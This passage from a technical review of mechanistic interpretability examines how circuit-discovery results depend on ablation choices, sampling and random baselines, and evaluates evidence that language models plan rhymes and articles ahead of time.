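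In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found 75 circuits in five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the text, and tested them with all three kinds of replacement. With activations from corrupted prompts, every circuit in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. With averages, the circuits' accuracy was between 14% and 68%, and with zeros, accuracy in the larger models fell to near chance. The search for circuits had also used corrupted prompts, so it selected circuits that would pass that version of the test.

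They also compared keeping only the circuit's connections active with keeping every outgoing connection of any component that sends at least one signal within the circuit. The second method gave scores up to 85 percentage points higher. A study that lists important connections but scores whole components can therefore greatly overstate how much its list explains.

Miller and colleagues show that the right replacement value depends on the question being asked. They used a tiny transformer whose program they knew because a compiler had written its weights. It computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only position information, which the model needs but which is the same for every prompt. Replacing that connection's signal with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, while replacing it with zeros breaks the program. The connection belongs to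 the circuit only if working out the position counts as part of the task. Similarly, they recommend zeros for someone who wants the indirect object circuit to include the decision to produce a name at all, and averages for someone who takes that decision for granted.

### How much the circuit changes with the data

A connection's effect varies from prompt to prompt, so Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate. A researcher wants to know each connection's average effect over all prompts of some kind, but can only average over a sample and then keep the connections with the largest averages. Small errors in the averages near the cut-off change which connections enter the circuit.

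In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often about half the mean effect. When Méloux and colleagues estimated the effects by attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

To see how this affects circuits, they drew 100 new samples from each dataset, with replacement, and repeated the whole search on each. They compared the results using the Jaccard index:

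overlap = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit).

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 have about 72% of their connections in common. The table gives averages over tasks and three models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The last column is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model gave different answers.

| What changed between searches | Overlap | Different answers |
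|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from one dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| A new dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| The wording of the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling changed the circuits more than new data did, which is odd because resampling is supposed to imitate collecting new data. The study doesn't isolate the reason.

The search settings mattered even more. On a task that requires choosing a later year, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, but they shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. On the indirect object task, two circuits of 6 and 9 connections shared just one. That case is less worrying because both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so neither described it well.

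Méloux and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

A better search removes some of the variation. The usual method moves the input in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the activation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead weight each gradient by how much the activation changed in that step. Suppose an activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 10, and rises to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 1. The usual method gives 5.5, while the new one gives 1, which is the activation's actual contribution. In tests on four models, the new method's circuits from separate samples overlapped at least as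 much as the usual method's, and often more.

Wu and colleagues also explain why Miller and colleagues saw faithfulness scores in the tens of thousands of percent on some prompts. Faithfulness divides the change in the circuit's preference between the clean and corrupted prompts by the change in the full model's. If the model's preference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, faithfulness is 2,100%, although the changes differ by only 0.2. Across prompts, the worst scores tended to come from such small denominators. For single prompts, the difference between circuit and model is therefore a better measure than the ratio.

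### Unreliable methods or several descriptions of one computation

Low overlap between circuits could mean that the search is noisy, that the model computes the answer differently on different prompts, or that several circuits describe the same computation equally well. Méloux and colleagues measured this instability and consider it serious enough to undermine current reporting of circuits, but they note that their measurements don't establish its cause.

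Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, give a simple example in which more data would not identify a single correct circuit. An input X is 0 or 1, components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Setting B to 0 leaves the output equal to X, so A alone is a perfectly faithful circuit. B alone is also perfectly faithful, as are the two together. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable. Extra interventions distinguish all three circuits. If a researcher sets A to 0 in the full model, the output still equals X, but the circuit containing only A outputs 0 even when X is 1. Only the circuit with both components matches the full model under every such intervention.

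Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for this situation in trained language models. They sorted words into four bands by how often each occurs in Pythia's training data, then searched for a copying circuit using words from each band and from a mixed set. They ran every search three times with new words. Circuits from the same band had an overlap of 0.385 to 0.795, depending on the model, and the overlap between circuits from different bands was only 0.013 to 0.032 lower.

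Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits for copying rare and common words differ in structure but implement one computation, though the overlaps alone might suggest different computations. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that the team trained on a task with two different rules.

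Some of their results fit this conclusion less well. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits from common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. They attribute this gap to size, since the circuits from rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits from common words. The circuits also ignore token positions, so the tests could miss differences in where the copying happens.

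Wu and colleagues located a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts that required GPT-2 small to match a verb to its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates on other tasks and in a second model. In one case, patching a circuit that was found on another prompt and meant to favour plural verbs made the model favour singular ones. They argue that no single circuit may cover a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

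The two findings are compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words of the prompt and kept its structure, while Wu and colleagues changed the structure. However, Wu and colleagues rely mainly on low overlap between circuits, and the copying study shows that low overlap is not enough to establish different computations. A stronger test would score each template's circuit on the other templates' prompts. Until someone does this systematically, connections that recur across searches are safer to trust than any single circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues raised their circuits' accuracy by about 5 percentage points by keeping only the connections found in at least two of their three runs.

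### What the methods report when there is nothing to find

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem, because probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. For example, Makelov and colleagues searched an MLP with random weights and still found a direction that changed the answer.

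The proposed remedy is to run the same method on B networks with the same design but random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048.

Méloux and colleagues applied this test to linear probes on BERT, using 100 random networks. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers.

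The other layers may still contain the information. As with Hewitt and Liang's untrained network, a probe can read much of it from the words themselves, and the test measures whether training added anything beyond that.

Méloux and colleagues used a different random baseline to test whether Pythia-160M computes where places are. They kept the model's trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and the output of the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers explained clearly more, so the trained layers had contributed something beyond the word vectors.

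Methods that label features automatically can also fail to distinguish random networks from trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, sparse autoencoders trained on random versions of Pythia scored about as well as those trained on the real models.

One control for a circuit is to repeat the whole search on random networks and compare the faithfulness scores. A much easier test to pass is a comparison with random sets of connections in the trained model, because a random set usually breaks the path from input to output. All 75 of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits beat 100 random sets of the same size.

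### Why samples from one prompt pair are not independent

A language model can complete the same prompt in many ways, so researchers often patch one pair of prompts repeatedly and count how often the answer changes. Because these samples share the same words, a patch that works unusually well for one pair will tend to do so in every sample from it. According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a group of samples counts as one observation if the results within it are perfectly correlated, while each sample counts as a separate observation if they are uncorrelated.

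With k pairs and m samples from each, the standard error of the average is

√(τ²/k + σ²/(km)),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true rates between pairs and σ is the standard deviation of samples within a pair. More samples per pair shrink only the second term. Suppose τ is 0.2 and σ is 0.45. Twenty samples from each of 5 pairs give a standard error of 0.10, while 5 samples from each of 20 pairs give 0.06 for the same number of runs. Treating all 100 samples as independent would give 0.05 in both cases.

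Resampling whole pairs gives an interval that accounts for differences between pairs. The researcher draws k pairs at random with replacement, keeps all the samples from each, computes the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Differences between pairs widen it because some draws include an unusually responsive pair twice and others omit it.

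Ma and Rui's rhyme study used five prompt pairs with 20 samples each. Its strongest newline patch had a success rate of 63%, with an interval from 48% to 78% after accounting for the grouping of samples by prompt pair. Treating the 100 samples as independent would have given about 54% to 72%. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because five pairs are too few to show how much pairs can differ. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard interval formulas can fail on small sets of grouped questions.

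### Circuits with proofs

All of these scores come from a finite set of prompts and replacement values, so a circuit might fail on the next one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits that provably match the full network over a continuous range of inputs. For every input z within a small distance of the chosen examples, they require

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ,

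where δ is the largest difference allowed. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and use verification software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. The search removes a component only if the proof still succeeds without it.

They compared this with an ordinary search that checks only sampled inputs. All of the verified circuits stayed within the limit over the whole range, and the table shows how many of the ordinary circuits did.

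| Images | Ordinary circuits that held | Average size, ordinary and verified | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The verified circuits were only slightly larger, but the ordinary search took less than a second.

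Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit works for a whole range of replacement values. Circuits found using zeros as replacements met this standard in 38% to 58% of cases, and those found using averages did so in 33% to 63%. In the example with two copies of X, this standard would rule out the circuit containing only A, because replacing B with 1 makes the output wrong when X is 0.

A circuit can be proven faithful and still contain components it doesn't need. Suppose one component gives the right answer and two others cancel each other out. Removing only one of the two breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one component at a time will keep both, even though the circuit would work without them. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the inputs and replacement values, their search doesn't keep components that could be removed together.

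So far the method works only on small image classifiers, with circuits made of neurons or image filters. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models. Applying the method to language models would also require a different range of inputs, because a small change to a word's vector usually produces a vector that doesn't match any word.

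## Rhyming couplets tested with all three methods

Ma and Rui used probing, activation patching and path patching to find where a model holds the rhyme it is about to use. They tested 14 models from three families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

### Two definitions

In their terms, a site contains a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe there predicts the last word of the second line substantially better than probes at other positions do. A site is a *causally active planning site* if replacing its activation with one from a run with a different rhyme substantially shifts the ending towards that rhyme.

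Ma and Rui don't specify how much counts as "substantially". Their second definition is also broader than its name suggests. The last word of the first line meets it in nearly every model, because changing "fright" to "fear" inside the model changes what the second line should rhyme with. The same would happen in a model that doesn't plan and only uses "fright" when it produces the rhyming word. The newline is a better test, because it holds information about the rhyme only if the model has moved it there.

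Both definitions also concern only the final word. A site could meet both without affecting any of the words in between, so neither tests for backward planning.

### What the probes found

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets for the probing experiment. Ma and Rui removed the second lines, had each model write new ones, and trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the ending the model would write. They tested the probes on the other 200.

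Probes at the last word of the first line did best in early layers and got worse in later ones. Probes at the newline also did well, and both did much better than probes at positions in the second line. To compare models, Ma and Rui measured how much more accurate probes were at the newline than at the first token of the second line, and took the largest gap at any layer. In Gemma-3, this gap grew from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. In the other two families, the gap was clear in the largest models but not in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

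On ordinary text, the control, probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. Eight tokens is the average distance from the newline to the rhyme in the couplets. The couplet probes predicted the rhyme from the newline far better, so their success doesn't come from activations generally containing information about text that far ahead.

But the control doesn't show that the newline activation contains more than a copy of the word before it. In ordinary text, a word rarely restricts the word eight tokens later as tightly as a rhyme does. "Fright" narrows the ending of a couplet to a short list, so a probe that could only detect "fright" in the newline activation would easily beat the control. Ma and Rui don't report a stricter baseline, such as a classifier given only that word.

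The growth with scale is also hard to interpret, because larger models rhyme more reliably. Hanna and Ameisen (2026, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*) found that larger Qwen3 models rhymed more accurately, reaching about 60% at 14 billion parameters. If a model's endings depend more on "fright", a probe can predict them better by recognising "fright", even if the newline represents the word no more clearly than in a smaller model.

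Choosing the layer with the largest gap also exaggerates the advantage. With 200 test couplets, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of up to about 0.05, so the largest of a few dozen differences could approach 0.1 by chance. That could explain much of the 0.11 gap in the smallest Gemma-3 model, but not the 0.38 gap in the largest.

### What patching added

The patching experiment used five pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, and fright and fear. The words in each pair have similar meanings, so a change of topic is unlikely to explain a change of rhyme. For example, after a patch from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt, a model ended the line with "someone would appear".

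The prompts also include the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". This keeps the two runs aligned, but it also prevents the experiment from showing whether a plan at the newline affects how the line begins.

For each pair, Ma and Rui sampled 20 versions of the second line and counted how many rhymed with the word from the other prompt. When they patched one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, this redirection rate peaked at 63% for the newline in layer 33, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. The table shows the results of patching all layers at one position together, which avoids choosing the best layer. Its second column shows whether the newline advantage in probing was clearly above zero.

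| Model | Clear probe advantage at newline | Redirected by patching last word | Redirected by patching newline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | No | 1% | 7% (3–14) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | No | 15% | 2% (1–7) |
| Qwen3 4B | No | 42% | 7% (3–14) |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 53% | 2% (1–7) |
| Qwen3 14B | Not stated | 63% | 7% (3–14) |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 76% | 1% (0–5) |
| Gemma-3 1B | Yes (0.11) | 37% | 1% (0–5) |
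| Gemma-3 4B | Yes | 78% | 0% (0–4) |
| Gemma-3 12B | Yes | 90% | 0% (0–4) |
| Gemma-3 27B | Yes (0.38) | 85% | 67% (57–75) |
| Llama-3 1B | No | 59% | 2% (1–7) |
| Llama-3 3B | No | 87% | 0% (0–4) |
| Llama-3 8B | No | 79% | 0% (0–4) |
| Llama-3 70B | Yes | 75% | 2% (1–7) |

Five models show a clear probe advantage at the newline, but patching there has little or no effect. They are the best evidence in the study that a model can carry readable information about a rhyme without relying on it. The clearest case is Gemma-3-12B, where patching the last word redirected 90 of 100 lines and patching the newline redirected none.

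The results for the two smallest Qwen3 models are little evidence for or against planning. Even patching the rhyme word itself redirected only 1% and 15% of their lines, so there was hardly any rhyming that the newline could have affected.

To test whether any disruption could produce the new rhyme, Ma and Rui also replaced the activation at the last word with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather. With these controls, the redirection rate stayed near zero in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, while real patches for "fright" and "fear" reached 90% and 96% at the best layer. The new rhyme therefore comes from information in the patch, not from general damage. However, they did not run these controls at the newline.

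They also checked the result by steering. For ten groups of rhymes, they calculated the average difference between activations for one group and another, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at a single position. Steering at the newline in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B redirected 85% to 95% of lines, but steering at the newline had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. The success rate is higher than with patching, perhaps because the multiplier pushes the activation further than an ordinary change of rhyme would. This check is useful mainly because it covers more rhymes.

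### Five heads between the rhyme word and the newline

Activation patching showed that the newline affects the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that bring the rhyme to the newline. They patched the output of each head at the newline in layers 27 to 45, one head at a time, and none of the patches had a measurable effect.

Next, they ranked the heads by their attention from the newline to the last word. Three heads put between 95% and 99% of their attention there: head 4 in layer 30 and heads 14 and 15 in layer 28. They patched the highest-ranked heads together in two ways. The first inserted the heads' outputs from the corrupted run. The second, path patching, inserted the outputs the heads produce when only the activation at the last word has changed.

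| Heads patched together | Outputs from the corrupted run | Path patching |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 46% | 57% |
| Top 10 | About the same as top 5 | 47% |
| Top 15 | Not reported | 32% |

In the first version, patching one, two or three heads had almost no effect. Replacing the whole residual stream at the newline in the best layer had a 63% effect, and path patching five heads recovered about 90% of that. Randomly chosen heads did not redirect any lines at any set size, and neither did a control set based on the comma. Patching the comma's own residual stream also had almost no effect, so the comma probably isn't important for carrying information to the newline.

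The two versions may be equivalent, because the prompts differ only in the last word of the first line. If Ma and Rui replaced the activations at that word from the first layer onwards and froze nothing else, every later position would have computed exactly what it did in the corrupted run. Both versions would then have inserted the same outputs, and the difference between 46% and 57% would be sampling noise. The outputs could differ if the replacement started at a later layer, but Ma and Rui don't say which layer they started from.

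The 90% figure is also uncertain. The path patching rate ranged from 44% to 57% for sets of five to nine heads, and five heads gave the highest rate. Choosing the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the true rate. If the true rate is nearer 44%, the heads recover about 70% of the full effect. The interval for the recovered share also extends above 100%.

Ma and Rui interpret the decline after five heads as a sign that these five form a distinct mechanism. Some of the added heads may instead make the new rhyme less likely, just as GPT-2 small's negative heads make the right name less likely. Replacing the whole residual stream changes the contributions of all earlier heads and still redirects 63% of lines, so the harm from the extra heads must depend on what else changes. Some of the decline could also be noise, since there were only five prompt pairs.

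### Whether attention weight picked the right heads

Ranking heads by attention weight could miss important ones, because a head with 20% of its attention on "fright" might copy a strong signal about the word's sound, while a head with 99% might copy only its meaning. The evidence that the chosen heads carry the rhyme comes from the patches, since patching random sets of the same number of heads had no effect.

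The patches show that the five heads are sufficient to redirect many lines, but not that all five contribute or that no other set would do as well. To test whether the heads are necessary, a researcher could replace the whole residual stream at the newline while keeping the five heads' original contributions. If the new rhyme then disappeared, the heads would be necessary for most of the effect.

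Patching single heads had no effect, but this is also only weak evidence that none of them matters much, because the score changes only if the line ends with a different rhyme. Suppose five heads each contribute a fifth of the signal, and the ending changes only when more than three-fifths of the signal has changed. Patching any one head would then leave the score the same, even though all five matter. Measuring the probabilities of words that fit each rhyme would reveal smaller contributions.

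The same caution applies to MLPs. Patching the highest-ranked MLP outputs at the newline redirected no lines, with an upper limit of 4%. This is good evidence that these outputs don't carry enough of the rhyme to change the ending by themselves. But the attention heads were still supplying the original rhyme during these patches, so the MLPs may strengthen or refine that signal even if they can't override it.

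Path patching also covers only the first half of the route, from the rhyme word to the newline. Ma and Rui don't identify the heads that carry the rhyme from the newline to the end of the second line.

### The missing base rate

In Ma and Rui's results, three Qwen3 models have an interval of 3% to 14% for newline patching. This contradicts their statement that Gemma-3-27B is the only model whose interval excludes zero.

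The patched rate should be compared with the rate in unpatched runs, which they don't report, rather than with zero, because a line can end in the other prompt's rhyme by chance. For example, a model that fails to rhyme with "dark" might still end the line with "light" because it suits the scene, and this would count as redirection towards "night". In a steering test in *Planning or Improvisation?*, 21 of 720 lines (2.9%) written without steering ended in the target rhyme, in a case where the original and target rhymes shared a vowel.

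Part of the 7% could be a real effect of the newline, because other results suggest that chance rhymes were rarer than that in these experiments. Patching any single position after the newline redirected no lines, even when Ma and Rui patched every layer. Patching the last word in Qwen3 0.6B redirected only 1% of lines, and frequent chance rhymes should have raised that figure too.

The effect could also come from a single pair of prompts. The intervals in the table treat all 100 lines as independent. If all seven redirected lines came from one pair, about a third of resamples of the five pairs would leave that pair out, since (4/5)⁵ ≈ 0.33, so an interval that accounted for the grouping would include zero. The effect in Qwen3 also shows no trend with model size. In order of size, the values are 7%, 2%, 7%, 2%, 7% and 1%.

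The results outside Gemma-3-27B are therefore evidence that the newline has at most a small effect. For patches to single layers, the intervals that account for grouping reach as high as 21% in some Qwen3 models. In the Llama-3 models they stay at or below 9%, so the evidence against a large effect is stronger for those models.

The study also doesn't measure the largest effect a patch could have, which would be the share of lines that rhyme with "fear" when the prompt really ends in "fear". Patching the last word at every layer gives a rough substitute, which is 85% in Gemma-3-27B. Patching the newline gives 67%, or about 79% of that estimated maximum.

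### Whether the null results hide a second route

A newline patch may have no effect on a model that can still read the rhyme directly from "fright".

The score could also miss some effects because it counts only lines that adopt the new rhyme. A patch that stopped the model from rhyming altogether would score zero. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reports an effect of this kind at the last token of a prompt in Gemma 2 2B, where the patch lowered the logit of the model's top prediction by 9.72 but never produced the intended rhyme. Counting how often the original rhyme survives would reveal such disruption. *Planning or Improvisation?* did this for newline patches in the same model and found no clear change. The original rhyme survived in 384 of 1,260 patched lines, compared with 357 without the patch.

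In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching a new rhyme into the last word usually changed the ending to match, even in layers where a probe could already read the original rhyme at the newline. The newline still held the original rhyme after the patch, so that information was not enough to preserve the rhyme in the ending.

In smaller Qwen3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found a mechanism that fits this. Near the end of the second line, attention heads attend to the last word of the first line and carry forward information about its sound. Redirecting the attention of five such heads made the models rhyme much less often but didn't stop them completely, so other heads probably contribute too.

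The newline could still serve as a backup when a model can't read the last word. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-3-27B by blocking the second line's attention to these two positions. The model still rhymed well when they blocked only the last word or only the newline, but not when they blocked both.

So even the model with a clear handoff has two usable routes. In its later layers, the newline has more influence when the two positions conflict, but the model can rhyme without it. Ma and Rui don't report this test for the other models, so their results can't rule out a backup route in those models.

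The last-word patches in Gemma-3-27B also suggest that the model uses the rhyme information it stores at the newline. After about layer 30, patching the last word had much less effect, although the newline still held its original activation. This is evidence against a concern Ma and Rui raise about their own result, that the newline might affect the output only when someone inserts a different activation there.

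### Whether five pairs are enough

Five pairs are enough to show that the newline matters in Gemma-3-27B. At layer 33, the redirection rate was between 40% and 90% for every pair, so the average doesn't depend on one unusual prompt. The steering check showed the same pattern across ten groups of rhymes.

The sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect accurately. A standard correction for small samples widens the interval from 48–78% to roughly 39–87%, which is still far above any plausible base rate. The comparison between sets of heads is less certain because the differences are smaller.

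Only one of these models has a strong newline effect, and we would not learn why by testing more pairs. Size alone can't explain it, because Llama-3.1-70B is larger and has almost no effect. The cause could be something about the Gemma family that appears only above 12 billion parameters, or some other difference in how this model was trained, but Ma and Rui leave the question open.

### What survives

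The difference between Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B is the best-supported finding. Both models have readable information about the rhyme at the newline, but replacing that activation redirects most lines in the 27B model and none in the 12B model. No plausible base rate or choice of layer would remove this difference. The claim that five heads bring much of the rhyme information to the newline in Gemma-3-27B is also well supported, though the number of heads and their share of the effect are uncertain.

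For most of the other models, we can conclude only that changing the newline has little effect while the model can still read the rhyme word, not that the newline plays no part.

It is still unclear whether the newline in Gemma-3-27B holds a chosen word or only the sound of "fright". A better test would use two prompts whose first lines end in the same word but lead the model to end the second line with different words, such as "night" and "light". If patching the newline changed which of these words the model used, the newline would have to hold more than the rhyme's sound.

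## Why studies of planning reach different conclusions

Whether a representation counts as a plan depends on the definition. Suppose Gemma-3-27B's activations at the newline represent the sound of "fright" but no particular word that rhymes with it. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, would treat this as a plan if a probe could use it to predict a property of the coming response from the prompt. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, would not, because they require a representation of the exact future word and check that suppressing it changes the output. Hanna and Ameisen, and Maar and colleagues, also require interventions, but they accept a representation of something broader, such as a rhyme.

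| Study | What the model has to represent | What has to happen when researchers change it |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Any property of the response | Nothing, because the definition needs no intervention |
| Nainani and colleagues | A particular later word | That word disappears, and the next word and at least one other word before it change |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A later word or concept | The later word changes, and the words before it lead up to the new one |
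| Maar and colleagues | A property of the later word, such as its rhyme | The property changes, and the words before it make the new one more likely |

Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference between forward and backward planning with "The capital of Texas is Austin". If a representation of "Austin" at the word "Texas" causes the model to write "Austin" two words later, the model is planning forward. It is planning backward only if that representation also causes it to write "is". Backward planning is unlikely here, since anyone could predict "is" without knowing the capital.

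For couplets, most of the disagreement is about backward planning. If a researcher changes "fright" at the end of the first line, even an improvising model changes its final rhyme. The words between the two are better evidence of planning, because an improvising model would not adapt them to the coming rhyme.

### Planning inferred from probes alone

Dong and colleagues trained probes on activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six properties of the response. In one task, the prompt gave a story's opening sentence and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal, and the probe had to predict which of four animals the model would choose. The probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer, did better than guessing on all six properties. Dong and colleagues call this strong evidence that models plan part of a response as soon as they read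 the prompt, but leave open whether the representations the probes detected influence what the model writes.

A probe could predict later words without finding a plan. A frog is more likely than a fox in a story that opens beside a pond, so a probe could predict the animal from the setting. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the task doesn't require planning.

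They also repeated the animal experiment. In Llama-3-8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues had used, the probe's F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first. F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of an animal that are correct and the share of that animal's appearances that the probe finds. Guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25. The scores were near 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and below 0.5 for the other Qwen3 models.

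Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and patched the activations at the last token of the second prompt into the first at every layer. This replaced everything the probe could have read. In every model tested, the animal switched to the second prompt's in fewer than 10% of cases and changed at all in fewer than 30%.

Even the 10% may overstate the effect. If a disrupted model picked evenly among the other three animals, a third of its changed answers would match the second prompt by chance. A 30% rate of change would therefore produce matches in 10% of cases even if no plan had been transferred.

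Hanna and Ameisen point out that the patch worked better in Llama-3-8B than in the Qwen3 models. They also note that several representations might contribute to the choice, in which case a researcher would have to change them all. The patch also left the story's opening sentence in place, where later tokens could attend to it. As with newline patches in couplets, the model might have used the patched information if it had lacked another source.

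They still consider planning unlikely here, because the words before the animal rarely fit only one animal. In one sentence, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious. The retest is good evidence that the information these probes read usually doesn't determine the animal, but weaker evidence that the models have no plan anywhere.

### Claude and Gemma on the same couplet

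Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the newline after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the next line changed from "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was a powerful habit", losing both the word "rabbit" and the comparison that led up to it.

Lindsey and colleagues also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The lines don't rhyme, so the injected features must represent more than a sound, and the words "meadow's verdant" lead up to "green". Injecting "rabbit" into another poem gave "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which they list as a success although it doesn't end in "rabbit".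 The features may therefore represent the animal more than the word. These results are the most direct evidence of backward planning in a couplet, but they come from a few poems and one closed model, and some of the interventions were very strong.

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." For each word of the new line, they found a set of features that accounted for at least 60% of the model's prediction. They then looked for features that promoted a later word and, when suppressed, changed both that word and the words leading up to it. They found none. Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, so Nainani and colleagues conclude that Gemma improvised.

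This fits the finding in *Planning or Improvisation?* that newline patches in Gemma 2 2B rarely changed the rhyme. But the test is narrow. The features that contributed to "habit" included some for sounds, such as "/t/" and "/et/", and others for compulsion, such as "must". A sound feature that was active early and shaped the line could count as a plan by Maar and colleagues' criteria, but not by Nainani and colleagues' unless "habit" was among the words it most strongly promoted. The search also covered only one poem and only MLP features, so it would have missed a plan carried by attention heads.

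Nainani and colleagues studied 60 short programming tasks that the same model solved correctly. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and gave the other 36 neither label. They did not count cases where the later word already appeared in the prompt or where suppressing the feature produced nonsense.

In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second item. It had written "sorted(marks" and was about to write a comma and then an instruction containing the index "1". A feature that promoted "1" was already active. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket instead, and it never wrote "1".

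That result meets the definition, but the disappearance of "1" adds little evidence that the model planned it. Once the model has closed the bracket, it has nowhere to put the index, so any intervention that removed the comma would probably have removed "1" too. The case for a plan therefore depends on whether the feature represents "1". Nainani and colleagues report that some features passed both tests even though, of the ten words each feature promoted most strongly, only one appeared later and the other nine seemed unrelated to the task.

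The labels partly predict which tasks the base model, without instruction tuning, can solve. It solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned model had improvised but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model had planned. If the two groups were equally hard, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 80 times, but the planning tasks may simply be harder.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to select the article before it outputs the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested how Qwen3 models select the article on 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which needed "an". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always output "a". The 14-billion-parameter model output "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the models between these sizes did so less often.

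They found features for words like "accountant" that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in cases where the model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting the same number of random features didn't help.

The feature for "accountant" raises the score of "an" partly through other features, including some that promote "an" itself, rather than only directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the feature while holding all the others fixed, which made the effect much weaker. This is good evidence of backward planning, but only one word ahead.

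Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in all 23 models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" and "heart", and steered each model from one noun towards the other. Steering towards "heart" made "a" more common and "an" less common.

Differences in design may explain why small models did better in Maar and colleagues' study. Their prompts included two examples, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", so the model had just seen both articles. Hanna and Ameisen's prompts included one random example, which used "a" about 77% of the time. The studies also used different scores. If a model gives "an" a probability of 5%, its top prediction is "a", and steering could raise that 5% to 20% without changing the top prediction. This would increase Maar and colleagues' score but not a count of correct top predictions.

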